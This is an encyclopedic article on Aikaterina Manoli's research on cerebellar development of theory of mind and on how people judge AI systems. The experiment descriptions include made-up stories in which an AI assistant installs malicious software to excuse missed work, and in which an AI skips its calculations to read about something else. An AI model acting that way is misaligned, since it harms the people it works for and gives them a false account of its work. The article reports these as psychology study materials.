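# Aikaterina Manoli: psychology research and work at the Sentience Institute

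## Training, posts and collaborators

Aikaterina Manoli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people understand other minds, including those they believe they see in machines. Manoli publishes as Aikaterina but appears as Katerina on most institutional pages. At the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig, Germany, Manoli used brain scans of children and adults to study the cerebellum's role in early social understanding. The cerebellum is a structure at the back of the brain best known for its part in movement. At the Sentience Institute, a small US nonprofit named after sentience, the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, Manoli studies how people judge and relate to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Manoli's regular co-authors there are Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis.

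The AI research belongs to human-computer interaction, a field between psychology and computer science. It examines whether users think a chatbot has feelings, whether they blame it when it does harm, and whether they think anyone owes it decent treatment, but not whether it actually has feelings. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) start from earlier findings that people readily blame and praise AI systems for what they do, even though, in the researchers' view, current systems cannot make conscious moral decisions.

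### Posts and degrees

Most of what is public about Manoli's career comes from two undated biographies on the Sentience Institute's website. In the older one, on a staff page, Manoli is a "Researcher" with a background in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and a PhD student in Leipzig. In the newer one, *Katerina Manoli*, Manoli is a "Research Scientist" with a PhD in cognitive and computational neuroscience. The staff page also lists a colleague's book as due out on 7 September 2023, so at least part of its text was written before then.

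Both biographies list research posts at the University of Glasgow, at Harvard, and at the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour, a research centre in the Netherlands. The newer one adds Kyoto University. Only the older one describes the work, which was on the perception of artificial agents and the ethics of human-AI interaction. If those posts came before the job at the Sentience Institute, as the wording suggests, Manoli was interested in AI before joining. But the evidence is one sentence on an employer's website, which gives no dates and cites no publications. Neither biography names a first degree or the university that awarded it.

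Manoli did doctoral research in the group of the neuroscientist Sofie Valk. The group's staff page, CNG Lab's *Our Team*, lists the topic as the role of the cerebellum in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, believe and intend. The project covered how the cerebellum connects to the cerebral cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and how the cerebellum's maturation affects young children's social understanding. Manoli received a stipend from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German scholarship foundation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' page *Katerina Manoli*.

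The end date of Manoli's doctorate is harder to establish. Manoli's group posted its main study of the cerebellum, *Functional recruitment and connectivity of the cerebellum supports the emergence of Theory of Mind* (Manoli, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2024), on 3 April 2024. The journal version (Manoli, Van Overwalle and colleagues, 2025) followed on 6 June 2025 under nearly the same title, with "supports" changed to the more cautious "is associated with". Both versions list the Faculty of Medicine at Leipzig University among Manoli's affiliations, and most doctoral students at the Max Planck Institute graduate from that university, so it probably awarded the degree.

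One list of those graduations, IMPRS NeuroCom's *Graduations & Awards*, includes thesis titles and runs to July 2025, but Manoli is not on it. This proves little, because NeuroCom is one doctoral school at the institute and Manoli's papers give another, the school for cognitive neuroimaging (CoNI). The undated student page, IMPRS CoNI's *Katerina Manoli*, lists Manoli among CoNI's current students but also gives NeuroCom as the school. None of these pages gives the thesis title or the year of the doctorate.

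Manoli's starting date at the Sentience Institute is not public either. The year-end summary that the Sentience Institute (2022) published in November 2022 does not mention Manoli, who was writing for the institute by May 2023. Manoli may have filled the researcher post for which the institute recruited in early 2023, but the only evidence is that the dates match. The two jobs certainly overlapped. The older biography describes Manoli as still a doctoral student, and the AI double standard paper of March 2025 lists both affiliations. In April 2026, the title page of *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) still gave the Max Planck Institute as Manoli's affiliation, alongside a Sentience Institute e-mail address. Manoli therefore did brain research and AI research at the same time for some years, rather than moving from one to the other.

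### The Sentience Institute and its aims

The Sentience Institute is a think tank that mainly studies "moral circle expansion". The moral circle is made up of the beings whose interests people take into account for those beings' own sake, so a country that makes cruelty to dogs a crime has widened its circle. The institute launched in 2017 with a focus on farmed animals, and in late 2020 it added artificial sentience, the possibility that machines will come to have experiences (Ladak, *2021 End of Year Summary*, 2021). It is longtermist, meaning that it gives great weight to effects on the far future.

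The Sentience Institute's current work focuses on "digital minds". Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, applies the term to any digital system that seems to have a mind's abilities, for example to reason, to feel emotion or to act as an agent. This definition lets the institute study public reactions to digital minds without first settling whether any machine really has a mind.

The institute is small and works from a virtual office. In 2022 it spent $154,362 up to November, 85 per cent of it on research. By July 2022 Effective Altruism Funds had given the institute $80,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $50,000, according to EA Forum's *Sentience Institute*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good. According to the older biography, Manoli had sat on the boards of several of its organisations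 and community groups in the UK and Germany since 2014, and had mentored science students at Effective Thesis, one of its projects.

This background matters because the institute is not neutral about what it measures. It wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of being, and it runs surveys and experiments on how much moral concern people extend to AI. In 2022 it planned to turn its findings on digital minds into a document for potential supporters, "making the case for it as a highly neglected, tractable cause area". In *2024 End of Year Summary*, Anthis (2024) wrote that the institute believes society will soon live alongside "a new class of beings". The researchers start from this premise, and none of the studies tests it.

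An aim of this kind can affect which questions the researchers ask, how they word them and which results they highlight, though it is unlikely to distort the calculations. For instance, a survey question about how to treat "sentient AI" invites people to imagine a machine that can suffer before they have said whether they think such a machine is possible.

The institute's studies have better safeguards than an advocacy group's research usually has. For both *The AI Double Standard* and *Digital Companionship*, the team preregistered its hypotheses, filing them publicly before analysing the data, and then publicly posted its materials, data and analysis code. Both papers appeared in established academic venues. The institute has also published results that did not help its cause. It reported in the journal *Anthrozoös* that, in an experiment with 1,520 people, information about welfare reforms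 such as cage-free eggs made no significant difference to opposition to animal farming. However, preregistration does not prevent bias in the choice of questions, so the wording of the surveys and the comparison conditions in the experiments deserve a closer look than the statistics do. This concern does not apply to the cerebellum study, which the Leipzig group carried out as ordinary neuroscience and which has no author from the institute except Manoli.

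### Collaborators and joint works

Janet Pauketat, a research fellow at the institute, is a social psychologist with a PhD in psychological and brain sciences from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Before joining, Pauketat studied collective emotions in social movements as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. Ali Ladak has a background in economics and cognitive science, and previously worked at an economic consultancy and at Charity Entrepreneurship, where Ladak compared health and development policies. By 2026 Ladak was affiliated with the University of Edinburgh. Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist who co-founded the institute, wrote *The End of Animal Farming*, chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators and began a doctorate at the University of Chicago. Anthis's more recent papers also list a Stanford affiliation.

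Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis had a research programme running before Manoli arrived. Anthis's curriculum vitae (University of Chicago website, 2024) lists their 2022 report on the first wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. AIMS asks a nationally representative sample of US adults about AI, and the institute repeats it to track changes in opinion.

Manoli has since collaborated with members of this group on five pieces of work. The earliest is a 2023 literature review on moral spillover, the transfer of a moral attitude or behaviour from one being, group or setting to another. *The AI Double Standard* reports vignette experiments on the same subject, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short story and then answer the same questions. A paper on the 2021 and 2023 AIMS results came out in 2025, as did a preprint on how people react to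 AI systems that act autonomously or seem to feel. The most recent, *Digital Companionship*, is about people who use chatbots heavily. It also involved two outside researchers, Hayoun Noh of Oxford and Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang of the University of Southern California.

| Work | Year | Venue | Authors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of moral spillover in human-AI interaction | 2023 | Sentience Institute blog | Manoli with institute colleagues | Literature review |
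| *The AI Double Standard* | 2025 | *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* (CSCW) | Manoli, Pauketat, Anthis | Two vignette experiments |
| AIMS survey results, 2021 and 2023 | 2025 | Peer-reviewed paper | Anthis first; Manoli a co-author | Repeated national survey |
| Autonomy and sentience | 2025 | Preprint | Manoli a co-author | Experiments |
| *Digital Companionship* | 2026 | CHI conference, Barcelona | Manoli, Pauketat, Ladak, Noh, Hwang, Anthis | Survey of 202 users and 30 interviews |

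By convention in psychology and human-computer interaction, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author often supervised it. By that convention, Manoli led *The AI Double Standard* and *Digital Companionship*, with Anthis as senior author. Manoli joined AIMS, an institute survey, after it had begun.

### Five basic concepts

LSE's *Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT)* defines sentience broadly as the capacity to feel at all, and narrowly as the capacity for feelings with a positive or negative quality, such as pain, boredom or joy. The narrow meaning matters here. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw is very probably sentient, whereas a smoke alarm makes a loud noise without being distressed by the smoke.

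Mind perception is the extent to which people attribute thought and feeling to another being, whether or not it has them. A driver who pleads with a car to start is doing a little of this, half in jest. The attribution can be more serious with chatbots, and researchers in human-computer interaction have long found that people respond to computers as social partners. A survey in which many people call a chatbot sentient measures mind perception and provides no evidence about whether the chatbot is sentient.

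Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, and so to deserve credit or blame. An adult who keeps a lost wallet deserves blame, for example, but a magpie that takes a ring does not. Manoli's experiments measure "positive" and "negative" moral agency separately, because people may think a being is quite capable of doing wrong but doubt that it would ever do good.

In philosophy, a moral patient is a being that can be wronged and deserves moral concern, and this standing is called moral patiency. A newborn baby has no moral agency but is a moral patient, because anyone who neglects the baby wrongs it. Most adults are both agents and patients, so the two are easy to confuse. People may well attribute only one of them to an AI system, for example by blaming a chatbot for bad advice while thinking that nobody could mistreat it. In these terms, the moral circle that the Sentience Institute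 hopes to widen is the set of beings that people accept as moral patients.

Theory of mind concerns the content of another's thoughts. If someone moves a flatmate's keys from the hall table to a drawer while the flatmate is out, anyone with a working theory of mind knows that the flatmate will look on the table first, because the flatmate still believes the keys are there. Most three-year-olds would get this wrong and point to the drawer. Children typically begin to pass such tests, called false-belief tasks, between the ages of three and five.

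## Brain imaging of how children come to understand other minds

Children with damage to the cerebellum often have severe and lasting social difficulties, whereas adults tend to have milder ones that clear up sooner. This may be because the cerebellum helps children develop an understanding of other minds, and adults, who already have that understanding, depend on the cerebellum less. Cerebellar damage around birth is the second-largest risk factor for autism, after having an identical twin with the condition, according to *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing*.

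In their 2025 paper, Manoli and colleagues looked for signs of this in healthy children. Neuroscientists knew that adults use the back of the cerebellum, especially two neighbouring areas called Crus I and Crus II, when they think about other people's thoughts. The team knew of no earlier research on whether the same areas are involved when theory of mind first develops. Manoli designed the study with Sofie Valk and Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann, then analysed the data and wrote the first draft. The fourth author, Frank Van Overwalle of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, advised on the analysis.

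### The false-belief task

Each child in the study had listened to an experimenter tell a story and answered questions about it. Some of the false-belief questions were about an object that had moved, like the flatmate's keys, and others were about a container whose contents had changed. For example, a boy sees his mother fill a tin with biscuits, and while he is out playing, his sister swaps them for crayons. The experimenter asks what the boy will expect to find in the tin, and why. A child who answers "crayons" has described the tin's contents instead of the boy's belief. The belief has to be false because a child could answer correctly about a true belief just by describing the facts.

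Manoli's team counted children who answered at least four of the six false-belief questions correctly as "passers" and the rest as "non-passers". The cut-off is debatable. Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues, who originally tested these children, sorted the three- to five-year-olds into three groups in *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years* (2018) and called those with three or four right answers "inconsistent". The newer study splits that middle group, counting children with three right answers as non-passers and those with four as passers.

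Failing the task does not prove that a child has no theory of mind. Infants under two already seem to take other people's mental states into account in tests that need no speech. And an older child may understand the boy's mistake but be unable to hold back the more obvious answer.

### Children, adults and a cartoon

The team used existing scans that Richardson and colleagues had collected from 122 children aged 3 to 12. In the scanner, the children watched *Partly Cloudy*, a Pixar cartoon of under six minutes about a cloud called Gus and a stork called Peck. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in brain cells.

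Many of these scans had cut off part of the cerebellum, a common problem. *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography* (Magielse, Manoli and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers have often shifted the scanner's field of view towards the front of the brain and so lost the bottom of the cerebellum. Of the 122 children, Manoli's team excluded 71 for this reason and analysed 41. The paper on these children does not explain what happened to the other ten.

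Of the 41 children, 22 were passers (average age 7.2) and 19 were non-passers (average age 4.4). The team compared the children with 78 adults who were scanned watching the same film, 22 from Richardson's project and 56 from the Caltech Conte Center. The researchers worked out their methods on the adults and then preregistered the analysis of the children.

The main comparison was between seven scenes about mental states, such as Gus's fear that Peck will abandon him, and nine scenes of bodily pain, as when an animal bites Peck. Each set lasts about a minute in total. Both show characters in trouble, so subtracting the response to the pain scenes from the response to the mental-state scenes should remove much of the response that watching any cartoon character would produce. "Activity" below therefore means a stronger response to the mental-state scenes than to the pain scenes.

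### Activity in Crus I and Crus II

Passers showed significant activity in the middle part of Crus I on both sides and in right Crus II. Several of these spots were close to where adults showed activity. Non-passers showed no significant activity in these regions, but did in an outer part of right Crus I and in lobule IX, another part of the cerebellum.

The 2024 preprint described the adult-like activation as "absent" in non-passers, but the journal version describes it only as not statistically significant. The later wording is more accurate because a test on 19 young children can easily miss a weak response. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other also do not show that the two groups differ. Better evidence comes from an analysis of all 41 children together, in which activity in the middle of Crus I rose with the false-belief score. That analysis found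 no significant association in Crus II.

Head movement is a further worry because it degrades fMRI signals, and young children often move during scans. Manoli and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups in the number of timepoints spoiled by movement (p = 0.27). But they also report averages of about 10 for passers and 43 for non-passers, with an effect size and confidence interval that imply a very large difference. At least one of these figures must be wrong. If the averages are right, noisier scans could explain part of the missing activity in non-passers, although the team included spoiled timepoints in its statistical corrections.

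### Connections with the cerebral cortex

The team then measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. In adults, thinking about other minds involves a network in the cerebral cortex that includes the precuneus (towards the back of the brain, near the midline), the temporoparietal junction (above and behind the ear) and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Right Crus II was more strongly connected with this network in passers than in non-passers, and more strongly still in adults.

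Right Crus I in non-passers had stronger connections with regions outside the network, some of which help with attention and memory. Manoli and colleagues suggest that younger children follow the mental-state scenes with general-purpose brain systems and later come to rely on more specialised ones. The connectivity finding seems sensitive to the details of the analysis. In the preprint, they had found few differences between passers and non-passers in right Crus I's connections. The journal version describes extra corrections for head movement, which may account for the change.

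### The direction of influence

Two regions whose activity rises and falls together could be influencing each other in either direction, or both could be responding to a third. To estimate direction, the team used dynamic causal modelling, which Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010), in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling*, describe as a framework for inferring hidden neuronal states from measurements of brain activity. The form used here rests on one equation:

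dx/dt = (A + uB)x + Cv

x is the level of activity in each chosen region, and dx/dt is how fast it is changing. A contains the fixed influence of each region on every other. B contains the changes in those influences during mental-state scenes, when u switches on. v represents the film's scenes of either kind, and C is their direct effect on activity. If the entry in A from Crus II to the precuneus were 0.2, for example, each unit of activity in Crus II would push activity in the precuneus up by 0.2 units per second.

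A second set of equations converts this hidden activity into the blood-oxygen signal that a scanner would record. The software simulates that signal, compares it with the real one and adjusts the values. *From descriptive connectome to mechanistic connectome* explains that the software looks for the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the values close to those assumed at the start.

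Most of the significant connections ran from the cerebellum to the cortex in passers, but from the cortex to the cerebellum in both groups of adults. Manoli called this "an inverse loop" in a Max Planck Society press release, *Cerebellum sets the stage for children's social abilities*. Manoli interprets it to mean that the cerebellum prepares the way for processes that later take place in the cortex. This fits a hypothesis in Van Overwalle's review *Social and emotional learning in the cerebellum* that a major function of the posterior cerebellum is to identify and encode sequences of events. On this view, a child who has often seen someone drop an ice cream and then cry could use the stored sequence to predict how the next person who drops one will feel.

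This is the paper's most striking result, but also its least secure. The word "causal" refers to the model, since the researchers did not alter activity in one region to see what happened in another. The result also depends on which regions they include. Even with only five regions, there are tens of thousands of possible causal models, and *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* notes that researchers usually cannot identify the correct one uniquely. According to *Structural and effective connectivity reveals potential network-based influences on category-sensitive visual areas*, methods of this type also cannot tell a direct connection from one that passes through another region. The authors acknowledge a further problem in the cerebellum, where the blood-oxygen signal poorly reflects the activity of the output cells, called Purkinje cells, which mainly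 inhibit other cells.

Some of the detailed results also complicate the simple picture of a reversal:

- The reversal between passers and adults was mainly in the fixed connections, which the model treats as independent of the scene. Very few connections changed significantly during mental-state scenes, so the result says little about thinking about minds in particular.
- Some influences increased activity and others reduced it, with no clear pattern.
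- When the team compared passers directly with non-passers, passers had four stronger connections. Two ran from the cerebellum to the cortex and two ran the other way.
- In 9 of the 19 non-passers, the software found no activity in right Crus I even at a very lenient threshold. The team used the group's average location for them instead.

The direction of influence may depend on what people are doing as well as on their age. In the study *Human cerebellum and social navigation* (2025), the precuneus's influence on left Crus II grew stronger while left Crus II's influence on part of the prefrontal cortex weakened. Children and adults may follow a cartoon differently, which could partly explain the difference in direction.

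Manoli and colleagues point out that their result agrees with the evidence from brain injuries, but that evidence prompted the study, so it is not an independent test of the result. They propose a more direct test in which researchers briefly suppress activity in each region with magnetic pulses and see which loss impairs theory of mind more. Researchers can do this only in adults, so it would not settle what happens in children.

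### Separating theory of mind from age

Age is the main obstacle to interpreting all of these results. It correlated with the false-belief score at 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and children who passed were on average almost three years older than those who did not. Children also change in many other ways between four and seven, including language and self-control. The study is also cross-sectional, so it compares different children at one time and does not follow the same children as they learn to pass.

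Manoli and colleagues therefore repeated the analyses with statistical controls for age and sex, and they report the results in the paper's supplement. The link between false-belief score and activity in Crus I remained, and a link with Crus II also appeared. The connectivity results were less consistent. Differences between passers and non-passers shrank, and the connection between Crus II and the precuneus, which was stronger in passers in the main analysis, now appeared weaker in them. The researchers suggest that age and score are too closely related for the statistics to separate them properly. That is plausible, but it also means that these data cannot show whether the connections are related to theory of mind or simply to growing up.

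Controlling for IQ gave a similar activity result. However, the supplement reports the same correlation with false-belief score (0.72) for both IQ and age, and lists identical brain coordinates for the two sets of controls. These may be coincidences or copying errors, and the team's public analysis code should allow others to check.

The supplement describes no control for response inhibition, the ability to hold back an obvious answer, which Richardson and colleagues had measured in the three- to five-year-olds. In their own study of the cortex, regions of the theory-of-mind network were more closely connected in children who passed false-belief tasks than in those who failed, but the difference fell just short of significance once they controlled for response inhibition. They also found that the network was already distinct from the one for pain by the age of three and went on developing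 long after children passed the tasks. They saw no sudden change in the cortex when children began to pass. Manoli's results are compatible with an equally gradual change in the cerebellum.

To check the connectivity results on other children, the team used scans of 26 children aged two to five from the Baby Connectome Project, an American collection of scans of infants and young children. Their parents had filled in a questionnaire about how well the children understood other people's mental states. The results were broadly similar, with some discrepancies, and the team urges caution because the sample is small. The children watched no film, and the younger ones were asleep in the scanner, so this check could not test the activity result or the direction of influence during the film. The supplement mentions no control for age in this analysis either. Resting scans may also be a poor substitute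 for scans taken during a film. *Development of brain networks for social functions* (Richardson, 2018), a follow-up study, found that the properties of these networks were related to the brain's response to a film when measured during the film, but not at rest.

The authors list other limits. Only ten of the children were aged eight or over, so the study cannot show when the direction of influence might reverse. The team also fitted children's and adults' brains to the same standard template, although children's brains differ from adults' in size and shape. They add that their results are associations and cannot be used to predict how well a given child will do on the task.

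### Other work on the cerebellum

Manoli has since led a much larger study of how the cerebellum grows. In *Cerebellar growth is associated with domain-specific cerebral maturation and socio-linguistic behavior*, Manoli, Magielse and colleagues (2026) used scans of 751 people aged 1 to 21 to make growth charts for each part of the cerebellum, like those paediatricians use for height. Areas involved in language, memory and social thinking grew more steeply with age than areas involved in movement, and parts of the cerebellum tended to mature in step with parts of the cortex with similar functions.

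The researchers then asked whether a person's position on these charts predicted behaviour. Cerebellar growth accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about social behaviour and autistic traits, compared with 14 per cent for cortical growth. Cerebellar growth accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in language comprehension and did not predict reading, so the "socio-linguistic" link in the title is mostly social. The questionnaire does not test false-belief reasoning, and none of the participants had a diagnosed developmental condition. This study is cross-sectional too. The youngest participants also came from a different project from the rest, with little overlap in age, so differences between the projects could look like effects of growth.

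The paper by Magielse and colleagues, on which Manoli is second author, addresses the problem that led the first study to exclude so many children. When many scans miss the bottom of the cerebellum, published results cluster near the top, and in a standard meta-analysis this can look like agreement about what the top does. The team's new method compares the results for each kind of behaviour with the usual pattern of reporting across the literature, and counts only the agreement beyond that pattern. Across two databases, 54 of 138 types of task or behaviour mapped to specific parts of the cerebellum, with cognitive tasks mostly towards the back and sides.

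## Experiments on how people judge AI systems

Manoli's research on AI began with moral spillover. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviewed what psychologists knew about it in May 2023. Two sets of vignette experiments followed, the first about an AI that does wrong and the second about an AI that acts independently or has feelings.

### The 2023 review of moral spillover

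Manoli and Pauketat distinguish three types of spillover. In behavioural spillover, one behaviour makes another more likely, as when people who start saving water go on to save electricity. In contextual spillover, an attitude carries over from one being or setting to another. In a 2016 study, children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. In temporal spillover, a behaviour becomes more frequent over time, as when people who had started buying eco-friendly products bought them more often a year later.

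Much of the evidence comes from research on environmental behaviour. The dog study is closer to the question about AI, but families that keep dogs may differ from other families in ways that also affect how their children treat a robot.

People also often fail to do what they intend. A meta-analysis that Manoli and Pauketat cite found that taking up one environmentally friendly habit made people intend to take up others, but did not necessarily make them do so. Similarly, a person could come to believe that AI systems deserve protection but never vote for it. Manoli and Pauketat think that intentions lead to action more reliably when they fit a person's core beliefs, so they suggest promoting the belief that moral concern for AIs is important.

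Manoli and Pauketat write that the well-being of future sentient AIs depends partly on whether people extend their existing concern for other beings to AIs. They add that greater concern for AIs now might help sentient AIs hundreds of years from now. This is conjecture, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet found a long-term change in people's moral concern for AIs.

Hostility can spread, just as concern can. In one study in the review, people's low opinion of a criminal carried over to the criminal's biological relatives. Manoli and Pauketat warned that a low opinion of one AI might spread to all AIs and keep them out of the moral circle. They then worked with Anthis to test whether it does spread.

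### A story about sabotage

For *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave each person one of four versions of a story about an office assistant. The assistant was either a human or an AI, and behaved either badly or neutrally. This 2x2 design can show whether wrongdoing changes people's opinions, and whether it changes them more for AIs than for humans.

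In every version, the assistant does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information, and the department has an important deadline. In the bad version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone else's work, and many colleagues are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure, downloads specialised software and continues working.

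Participants then rated both the assistant and the assistant's group on three scales from 1 to 7:

- Six questions measured positive moral agency, for example by asking how likely the assistant was to save someone in danger at some personal risk.
- Six measured negative moral agency, for example by asking how likely the assistant was to break the law against an authority's instructions.
- Six measured moral patiency, with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".

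The agency questions covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six concerns that Moral Foundations Theory treats as the basis of moral judgement.

Study 1 had 720 participants. The assistant had no name, and participants rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. Study 2 had 684 participants and called the assistant "Ezal", a name that people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machine-like. Everyone in Study 2 rated both AIs and humans in general.

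### The double standard

Wrongdoing damaged the assistant's own reputation in both studies. The main question was whether it also damaged the group's. The averages for negative moral agency, where a higher number is worse, show the pattern most clearly:

| Study | Group | After neutral action | After wrongdoing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| 1 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
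| 2 | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| 2 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In Study 1, people thought worse of both groups, and the difference between the two changes was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In Study 2, the AI's sabotage raised the rating for all AIs by 1.10 points, while the human's sabotage raised the rating for all humans by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The difference was significant, and the researchers call it the AI double standard.

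The double standard is in how much participants' opinions changed. On this scale, where a higher number is worse, they rated humans in general worse than AIs in general throughout, although Manoli and colleagues write that they judged AIs "more harshly". Even participants who had just read about an AI saboteur gave AIs in general 3.61, while those who had read about a well-behaved human gave humans in general 4.05.

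The table also shows that the reaction to AIs was much the same in both studies, while the spillover to humans nearly disappeared in Study 2. The researchers speculate that this is because people see AIs as more alike than humans. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety in groups they belong to than in other groups. One bad human assistant may therefore reflect on other assistants but not on humanity, whereas one bad AI may reflect on all AIs. The researchers did not measure how alike participants thought AIs were.

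The starting points in the table suggest another explanation. Participants already thought humans fairly likely to do wrong, so a story about one dishonest assistant gave them little new information. A chatbot that sabotages an office to get out of work is much more surprising, and it would be reasonable to think worse of other AIs after learning that one had done this. The paper mentions surprise and people's lack of experience with AI as possible causes. If these are the main causes, the effect should shrink as people get to know AI systems better, and "double standard" is too harsh a name for it.

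Comparing the two studies cannot show why the spillover to humans stopped, because three things changed at once. Study 2 gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and asked every participant about both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped the spillover. Asking about both groups also let the team check that the AI story had not simply lowered participants' opinion of everyone.

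Many participants also misread the story. The team excluded 139 of 866 recruits from Study 1 and 182 of 866 from Study 2, largely because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was a human or an AI. In both studies, the smallest remaining group had read about the well-behaved human (160 and 149 people), and the largest had read about the well-behaved AI (193 and 183). Some readers probably mistook the human assistant for an AI because the job involved doing calculations and summarising information. If so, the human groups lost more of their careless readers than the AI groups did, which makes the comparison less fair.

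### Errors in the published figures

The researchers also compared the two individual assistants. They write that in Study 1 opinions of the chatbot changed more than opinions of the human, in line with earlier research on self-driving cars, but their averages show the opposite. Wrongdoing raised negative moral agency by 2.63 points for the human and 1.90 for the chatbot, and lowered positive moral agency by 2.12 points for the human and 0.87 for the chatbot. In Study 2 the human again lost more positive moral agency (2.27 points against 1.55) and more moral patiency (1.69 against 1.25), although the researchers state the reverse in their discussion. Opinions of individual human wrongdoers therefore mostly fell more than opinions of individual AI ones, and the double standard applies only to groups.

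Several other figures in the preprint cannot be right as printed. Some of the checks below use the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A difference usually has to be at least about two standard errors to count as significant.

- In Study 1, the text reports that wrongdoing lowered the individual chatbot's moral patiency, but the averages are 3.45 after wrongdoing and 3.23 after the neutral action. The 3.45 and both figures for the human are identical to those for the groups, so they are probably copying errors.
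- Also in Study 1, positive moral agency appears to fall by 0.97 for chatbot assistants and by 0.23 for human assistants, yet the test finds no difference between the falls. The overall averages make sense only if the two groups' neutral figures have changed places. The falls would then be 0.55 and 0.65.
- In Study 2, positive moral agency for AIs in general falls from 4.95 to 4.73. That is about 1.6 standard errors, but the preprint gives p < 0.001. The overall average of 4.71 is lower than both figures, which is impossible. A figure of about 4.47 after wrongdoing would fit, and would make the fall clearly significant.
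- Also in Study 2, moral patiency for humans in general falls from 6.59 to 6.34. That is about 3.5 standard errors, but the preprint gives p = 0.47. Part of the reason may be that the test assumes equally varied ratings in every group, whereas ratings of AIs varied about twice as much as ratings of humans. Such a test can miss a small change in the ratings of humans.

The main result does not depend on any of these figures, because the averages for negative moral agency are consistent with one another and with the tests. The last problem matters most for interpretation, because it suggests that a human's wrongdoing may have slightly reduced concern for humans in general. If so, the contrast with AIs is one of degree. Other researchers can check which figures are correct using the team's public data.

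### Related experiments

Research on honest mistakes supports the idea that people generalise more from one AI than from one human. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 vignette experiments on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. As Manoli and colleagues describe the results, an AI's failure affected opinions of similar AIs more than a human's failure affected opinions of other humans. Longoni's team attributed this to people's tendency to see algorithms as more alike than humans, which lends some support to Manoli's explanation. The findings also conflict, because Longoni's team found this difference among AIs and humans with similar responsibilities, whereas Manoli's team found none in Study 1, which made roughly the same comparison.

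Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry for errors in four more experiments, reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. They attribute the asymmetry to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Both this explanation and the one based on similarity could be true. Neither Longoni's team nor Dai's studied deliberate wrongdoing, so neither replicated Study 2 directly.

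Findings on individual wrongdoers are more mixed. Manoli and colleagues cite one study in which people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for an accident, and another in which people blamed an AI less than a human for a harmful decision. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies with 628 people on driving, medical and military decisions. Blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

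### Autonomy and sentience

A later set of experiments varied an AI's capabilities instead of its actions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate autonomy from sentience, which stories about AI tend to combine. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, and they include both sensing and feeling in sentience. Manoli was the third of four authors, and the paper appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026.

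In three pilot studies with 374 people in total, participants explained the two terms in their own words, ranked the capacities they associated with each, and tried out draft descriptions. They associated free will with both terms, so the two ideas overlap in many people's minds.

The main experiments were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" with much the same duties as Ezal. Each description included a short example in which a breeze cools the room:

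- An autonomous Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations.
- A sentient Corion feels intense pleasure and is happy for the rest of the day.
- A Corion with both capacities does all of this.
- A Corion with neither feels nothing and stays off until someone turns it on.

Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed Corion for a mistake and ordered Corion to work overtime while colleagues could stop working. Afterwards, the participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AIs in general.

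Experiment 1 (254 people) compared autonomy with no autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) compared sentience with no sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy (Experiment 1) | Effect of sentience (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (Corion) | 1.47 | 2.14 |
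| Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Belief that AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

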